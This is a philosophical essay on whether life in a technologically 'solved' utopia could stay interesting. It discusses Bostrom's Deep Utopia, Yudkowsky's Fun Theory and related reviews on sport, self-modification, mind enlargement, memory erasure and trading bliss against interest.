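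Agatonović (2025) makes a more fundamental objection, that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life depend on work, through which people have traditionally realised themselves. The strength of this objection depends on why work matters. A difficult game or craft could replace work if its value lies in developing people's abilities. But if work matters because others depend on the result, golf cannot replace it, and traditions and friendships can replace only a small part of it.

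### Sport without suspense

Alexander doubts that even games would stay exciting. A weightlifter's results depend on biology and training, and part of the excitement is that nobody fully understands either. Alexander imagines a computer that takes an athlete's genes and training plan and predicts without error how much they will lift a year later. A few people with ideal genes would compete to follow the perfect programme, and one of them would lose because they missed a session for a funeral. He thinks team sports would be harder to predict, though a computer might still give the Boston Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning, with only things like gusts of wind left uncertain.

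The difficulty here is that the computer can foresee the result, not that it is better at the game. People still enjoy chess, although computers have been far stronger than any human player for many years. Accurate forecasts could even make sports with an element of chance more exciting, because organisers who knew exactly how good the players were could arrange contests with even odds. In Alexander's weightlifting, however, a handicap would only produce a tie that everybody knew about in advance.

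Alexander's point about fairness is harder to answer. If athletes have robot bodies, the richest can buy the best one, and if they have biological bodies, their parents can choose their genes. He expects "talent" to become mostly a matter of arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage. This threatens artificial purpose in general, which depends on rules that exclude shortcuts. When people can redesign all their abilities, it is no longer obvious which are their own and which are shortcuts. Competitors could still agree on a standard body, as some sailing races require identical boats, but they would have to enforce the agreement.

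Alexander likes one part of *Deep Utopia* without reservation, a brief suggestion that utopia could be suspended in certain zones. These zones would have no rescue robots, so a climber who fell into a crevasse there could die. He recognizes that this raises awkward questions, such as what to do when a dying climber shouts that they regret the choice, and whether the law should allow zones without even a safe word. He also imagines an archipelago of places with different degrees of utopia, and wonders whether moving between them might make a richer life than staying in any one.

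Such zones would restore real stakes, but people who wanted to live a very long time could spend only a little of their time there. If each climb carried a 1% risk of death, someone who climbed once a year would have about an even chance of dying within 69 years. Someone who climbed only once a century would have a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years of climbing. A climber who died at forty would also lose thousands of years of life, instead of the few decades lost today.

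### Interest or only activity?

An artificial purpose does not by itself make a life interesting. Peer's purpose is artificial because he makes each table leg in his workshop, although as software he could presumably copy a single leg as often as he liked. His goal gives his days direction and effort, but they are still boring in the objective sense.

A purpose makes a life more interesting only if pursuing it keeps leading to something new and significant. Gorman compares two projects that could go on forever. One, taken from the philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski, is to master every musical instrument, inventing more when none are left. The other is to keep trying to paint one's best painting yet. The painter can keep changing technique, style, subject and colour, although personal bests will become rarer unless the painter keeps improving. Gorman thinks this project might stay interesting indefinitely,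 but is less confident about the musician's, because not every new instrument would be an interestingly different challenge. A musician who kept inventing instruments only to have something left to master would still have a purpose, but would be living much as Peer does.

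## Could redesigned minds keep life interesting?

Tea, kaleidoscopes and golf all leave people's minds as they are. In a solved world people would also have autopotency, the ability to modify themselves, including their minds. Someone who had run out of interesting things could remove their boredom, refine their taste, enlarge their mind or erase some of their memories.

### Removing boredom

Removing boredom changes only the feeling, so a life like Peer's would stay as boring as before. It might get worse, depending on what replaces boredom in prompting people to try something new.

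Bostrom imagines a replacement of this kind for pain in a passage that Peter McCluskey quotes in his *Book review* on Bayesian Investor. An "exoskin", a layer of sensors too thin to see or feel, would pull a hand off a hot plate without hurting. A person might likewise have a painless signal that an activity no longer taught them anything, and move on without getting bored first.

But a signal that replaced boredom would also have to make them want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky argues that a mind without our taste for novelty would explore only as a means to its other goals. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better methods until searching no longer helped, and would then repeat the best one indefinitely. In a solved world, a person who explored only for practical reasons could stop at once.

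Losing some kinds of boredom would do no harm. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own code and sees itself run the same routines each time. He thinks a mind that could edit itself might reasonably choose not to be bored by such routines, just as nobody wants to be bored with breathing or with learning from evidence. The novelty he cares about lies between those two extremes, in the games rather than the routines used to play them.

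### Refining taste

People could also learn to get more out of what they already have. Alexander's *Book review* describes giving a reader the refinement of the literary critic Harold Bloom, or creating minds that could appreciate art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. According to Alexander, Bostrom suggests that if even that art ran out, people could change their criteria of interestingness "a little" so that ever finer differences counted.

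A change to someone's mind might help them notice a difference or only make them care about it, and this matters because only the first involves discovery. A listener discovers something when they learn to hear how two performances of a Bach partita differ, but not when they already hear the difference, think it trivial, and edit themselves to find it fascinating.

One commenter on *Complex Novelty* defended table legs as a source of interest. Suppose a woodworker has a complete theory of table legs, then finds icky things crawling in the 89,402nd. The woodworker must now rethink the theory and test the new one. Close attention has found some real interest here, because the theory could turn out to be wrong. If Peer instead edited himself to be thrilled by every leg, whatever was in it, no leg would teach him anything.

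Yudkowsky thinks slightly recolouring the pixels in a video game doesn't make it a new game. He imagines aliens who disagree, and who would seem to us to be doing the same thing forever. He also imagines aliens with a stricter standard for novelty than ours, who might watch one day of one human life and never look at the rest of us. If our standard is only one among many, it is hard to say why people shouldn't adopt a more generous one.

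Bostrom's suggestion has no stopping point. If people relax their standard for what is interesting whenever they run short, they can never fail to meet it, so meeting it tells us little about their lives. A million small changes could turn a Shakespeare scholar into a connoisseur of table legs. Alexander explains that Bostrom can tolerate this because, at that point in the argument, art only has to reassure people that their pleasure isn't a cheat, and doesn't have to be interesting in itself. Relaxed criteria might be enough for that, but they redefine interestingness instead of supplying more of it.

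### Enlarging the mind

A larger mind could make discoveries that a smaller one never would, however long it lived. Yudkowsky defends this possibility in Fun Theory, his series of essays from December 2008 and January 2009 about what would make a future worth living in. He calls the range of worthwhile experiences "Fun Space".

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky begins with the opposite remedy, making minds less intelligent. Clever minds learn quickly and so run out of problems sooner, whereas chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person. Peer might therefore make himself so stupid that every table leg was a fresh challenge. But a chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube. Yudkowsky thinks that human Fun Space exceeds a chimpanzee's by much more than the difference in brain size, and that larger minds would gain in the same way. He notes that Egan seems to believe the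 reverse, that humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, enlarging people's minds would only make them faster, and they would run out of discoveries sooner.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, the supply of problems will last longer only if it grows faster than the speed of solving them. Suppose doubling a mind gives it four times as many worthwhile problems and lets it solve them twice as fast. The problems would then last twice as long. If it solved them four times as fast, they would last no longer than before, though the mind would solve more of them each year.

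In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) try to describe the relation between minds and Fun Space formally. They define a function, fun(*x*, *y*), which is either true or false for a mind *x* and a piece of information *y*. It is true only if *x* can turn *y* into knowledge and either *y* is new to *x* (novelty fun) or *x* enjoys working it out (process fun). Washing the dishes usually brings neither kind of fun. A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler had only process fun when he proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because he knew that Euclid had proved it some 2,000 years earlier.

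They expect enhanced minds to lose some process fun, since today's challenges would become too easy, but to gain novelty fun, since greater intelligence, longer lives and extra senses would give them access to more information. One of their examples is "qualia surfing", Richard Loosemore's term for moving one's consciousness between different bodies, including one that could swim in the atmosphere of Jupiter. This directly addresses the premise that people tend to make their most significant discoveries early, because an adult with a new sense would be a beginner again.

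Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they can't prove that Fun Space is infinite, and they think it almost certain that some human minds have access to only a finite part of it. Even a proof wouldn't settle the interestingness problem, because their function classifies each thing only as fun or not fun. A new episode of a favourite television series counts as much as discovering a continent. A life could contain infinitely many things that count as fun and still become less interesting every year, as in the 1/*k* model. Taken literally, their definition also makes any unfamiliar fact fun for anyone who can grasp it, including the product of 845 and 109, although they say that people find many novelties boring.

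### How long growth can last

A mind that never grew would have a finite number of possible states, so if it lived forever it would eventually return to one it had been in before, however rich the world around it. Yudkowsky adds that memories take up space, and doubts that a single human brain could hold every lesson people have ever learned without breaking down from so many unrelated associations.

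In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky calculates how long growth could go on. He supposes life must get 2% better every year and its value grows as the cube of brain size. The brain must then become ten times larger about every 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so he puts the maximum lifespan at about 28,000 years.

This figure is too high because it starts from a brain of a single atom. A human brain already contains about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves a little under 19,000 years. The speed of light would end the growth sooner, since in 19,000 years a mind could gather matter only from our part of the galaxy.

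The short lifespan depends on requiring improvement by a fixed percentage each year. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who needed only a fixed addition to their mind each year might last until the end of the universe. But he says this might not be enough, because people tend to notice proportional differences, so a fixed improvement might become imperceptible. Larger brains would also lay down larger memories. The result also depends on the assumed cubic relationship between brain size and the value of life. If each fixed addition to the brain doubled the value of life, even a 2% improvement every year would require only additions of a fixed size.

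Hanson suggested a way around the limit when he told Yudkowsky that he knew of no law capping the economic value of an atom. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He imagines a memory card that lists the first 10,000 record-holding machines in the Busy Beaver problem, and says he would understand a mathematician who valued it above everything else in the universe. But he doubts that anyone could enjoy the card's contents without unlimited computing power.

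How long growth could keep life interesting depends on how long a mind of each size can stay interested. A human brain could double in size about 179 times before it had used up the observable universe. If the mind stayed interested for a century at each size, it would reach that limit in about 18,000 years. If each doubling also doubled the time, reaching the limit would take more than 10⁵⁵ years, and the stars would have burned out long before. So with finite matter, growth can only postpone the limit, but the delay could be longer than anyone could use.

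A mind the size of a galaxy would have little in common with the human it grew from, which again raises Williams's worry about a changed character. Yudkowsky answers that he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. He thinks it may be enough if each later self can fulfil the goals it can see ahead. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, he also recommends that people get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence.

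### Erasing memories

People could forget old discoveries instead of enlarging their minds to reach new ones. Alexander imagines someone tired of utopia who decides to become Napoleon for a century. They enter a simulation with at most a vague memory of their past and are born on Corsica in 1769. The designers could improve on Napoleon's real life by giving every decision consequences and removing the downtime. Alexander also wonders whether people who regretted learning the truth about God could have that knowledge erased, and their IQ reduced to 100 so that they couldn't work it out again.

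Ordinary forgetting already lets us learn some things again, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out that relearning the vocabulary of a neglected language may be frustrating. Part of the frustration is presumably knowing that we used to know the words, and erasing the memory completely would remove that knowledge too.

Whether erasing memories makes a life more interesting depends on how we count repeated discoveries. Suppose someone lives the same century a hundred times and forgets it each time. In the 1/*k* model, each century brings discoveries worth 5.19 units. If a discovery counts every time the person makes it, the ten thousand years total 519 units, compared with 9.79 for someone who kept their memories. If it counts only once in a life, the total is 5.19, so erasing memories makes the life less interesting.

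Counting afresh makes sense if we care about how interesting life is to the person at the time. It is a much less plausible measure of how interesting the whole life is, since the hundredth identical century adds nothing new. Another reason against it is Yudkowsky's advice in *31 Laws of Fun* that life shouldn't become "a series of disconnected episodes with no long-term consequences".

The plan would work better if the person lived a different life each time, perhaps Napoleon's and then Elvis's, although each would still begin with learning to walk and talk. It would also help if the person got their memories back afterwards. Alexander imagines people waking from a simulation to see a scoreboard of how morally they had acted, then having to justify their actions to wiser versions of themselves. Each life would then be an episode in a longer one, with consequences for what came next.

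Without such a connection, erasure seems to achieve nothing that having children would not. A newborn also finds everything new, and nobody has to forget anything. Erasure is better only for someone who wants to go on living themselves, and if they remember nothing of their earlier lives, they may get very little of what they wanted.

The simulation could also harm other people. Alexander points out that eighteenth-century France was full of starving peasants, prisoners and smallpox victims. If their simulated counterparts were conscious, they would suffer to make someone else's life interesting. To avoid this, the designers would have to leave the suffering out or fill the country with convincing characters who felt nothing.

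### When life feels wonderful

Keeping life interesting may not be worth the trouble. Alexander describes what well-designed bliss might be like in a solved world. Someone could walk through the woods at sunrise feeling both the joy they felt at the birth of their first child and Einstein's excitement when he first glimpsed relativity, then enjoy a different blend that afternoon. It isn't obvious that they should give up any of this for a more interesting life.

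The LessWrong writer who imagined Galactic Westeros contrasts its wars and trillions of often miserable inhabitants with "the Pod", where a hundred thousand monks sit in the deepest meditative bliss and nothing ever happens. The writer expects most people to prefer that Galactic Westeros exist, even if they wouldn't choose to live there.

The writer sees a danger in enjoying such a world from outside, compares doing so to touring slums for the experience, and calls interestingness a luxury good. The writer read Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* during a lonely and unhappy time and found its painless society appealing, although Huxley, who lived comfortably, meant it as a warning.

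The comparison involves too many differences to show how much interestingness matters. Someone might prefer Galactic Westeros just because it has far more people. A fairer test would compare the Pod with an equally large and equally blissful version of Pala, the livelier small society in the same post. Most people would presumably choose Pala, which suggests they give interestingness some weight. To find out how much, we would have to make life in Pala gradually less pleasant until the choice became difficult.

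Hammerton criticises Bostrom for not explaining how to make such trade-offs. Bostrom suggests that the rich experiences of utopia might make up for a lack of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh the different sources of value in a life against one another. The same problem arises for interestingness, and the method we choose can determine which life we judge better. Suppose one life scores 100 for pleasure and 1 for interest, and another scores 10 for each. If we add the scores, the first life is better, by 101 to 20. If we multiply them, the lives tie at 100, and a life that scores zero for interest is worth nothing, however pleasant. Yudkowsky's view that the future would lose most of its value if we lost boredom is closer to multiplying, while the view that enough bliss can make up for anything depends on adding.

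Hammerton suggests Bostrom might reply that he didn't intend to go deeply into the technicalities of value theory. This is a fair defence of the book, which sets out to explore our values, not rank them. But it is less helpful to someone deciding how much discovery to give up for bliss, who needs at least a rough ranking.

### Whose values?

Hanson doubts that Bostrom is asking about the right people, because he expects the inhabitants of a very advanced future to have values quite unlike Bostrom's, which Hanson associates with left-wing academics in rich Western societies. He complains that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having descendants as numerous as the stars, all of which people in other times and places have wanted. Hanson mentions that people in the Soviet Union apparently once hoped to find aliens because they assumed that beings that intelligent would be communists.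 He thinks it would be just as odd to expect our recent attitudes to be central to beings a billion years more advanced.

He is probably right that values will change a great deal. But curiosity is much older and more widespread than any academic fashion, so it may outlast most of our attitudes. When he finds what more capable creatures do more interesting than what we do, he is himself using interestingness as a standard, though as an onlooker.

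McCluskey makes a more personal version of the objection in his *Book review*. If he lives for millions of years, he expects large changes in how he feels about having a purpose. He regards the values Bostrom tries to satisfy as mostly adaptations to recent conditions. He also finds it strange that Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. He thinks this point is stronger than Bostrom's main arguments. The wish for an interesting life might fade in the same way, and people who no longer had it would not miss it.

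Values can drift over a million years without anyone deciding that they should, but that doesn't help a person with autopotency, who has to decide now which changes to make and can only judge them by their current values. They can't decide whether to remove their curiosity by asking if their future self would be content, because that self would be content even with something as dull as table legs.

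Removing one's curiosity may also be hard to undo, because a person without it may never want it back. Someone who keeps it can still remove it later. This is a reason to begin with small changes, as Yudkowsky advises in *31 Laws of Fun*, and to try changing a person's surroundings before modifying their mind. How much bliss would justify going further depends on how much the person cares about an interesting life.
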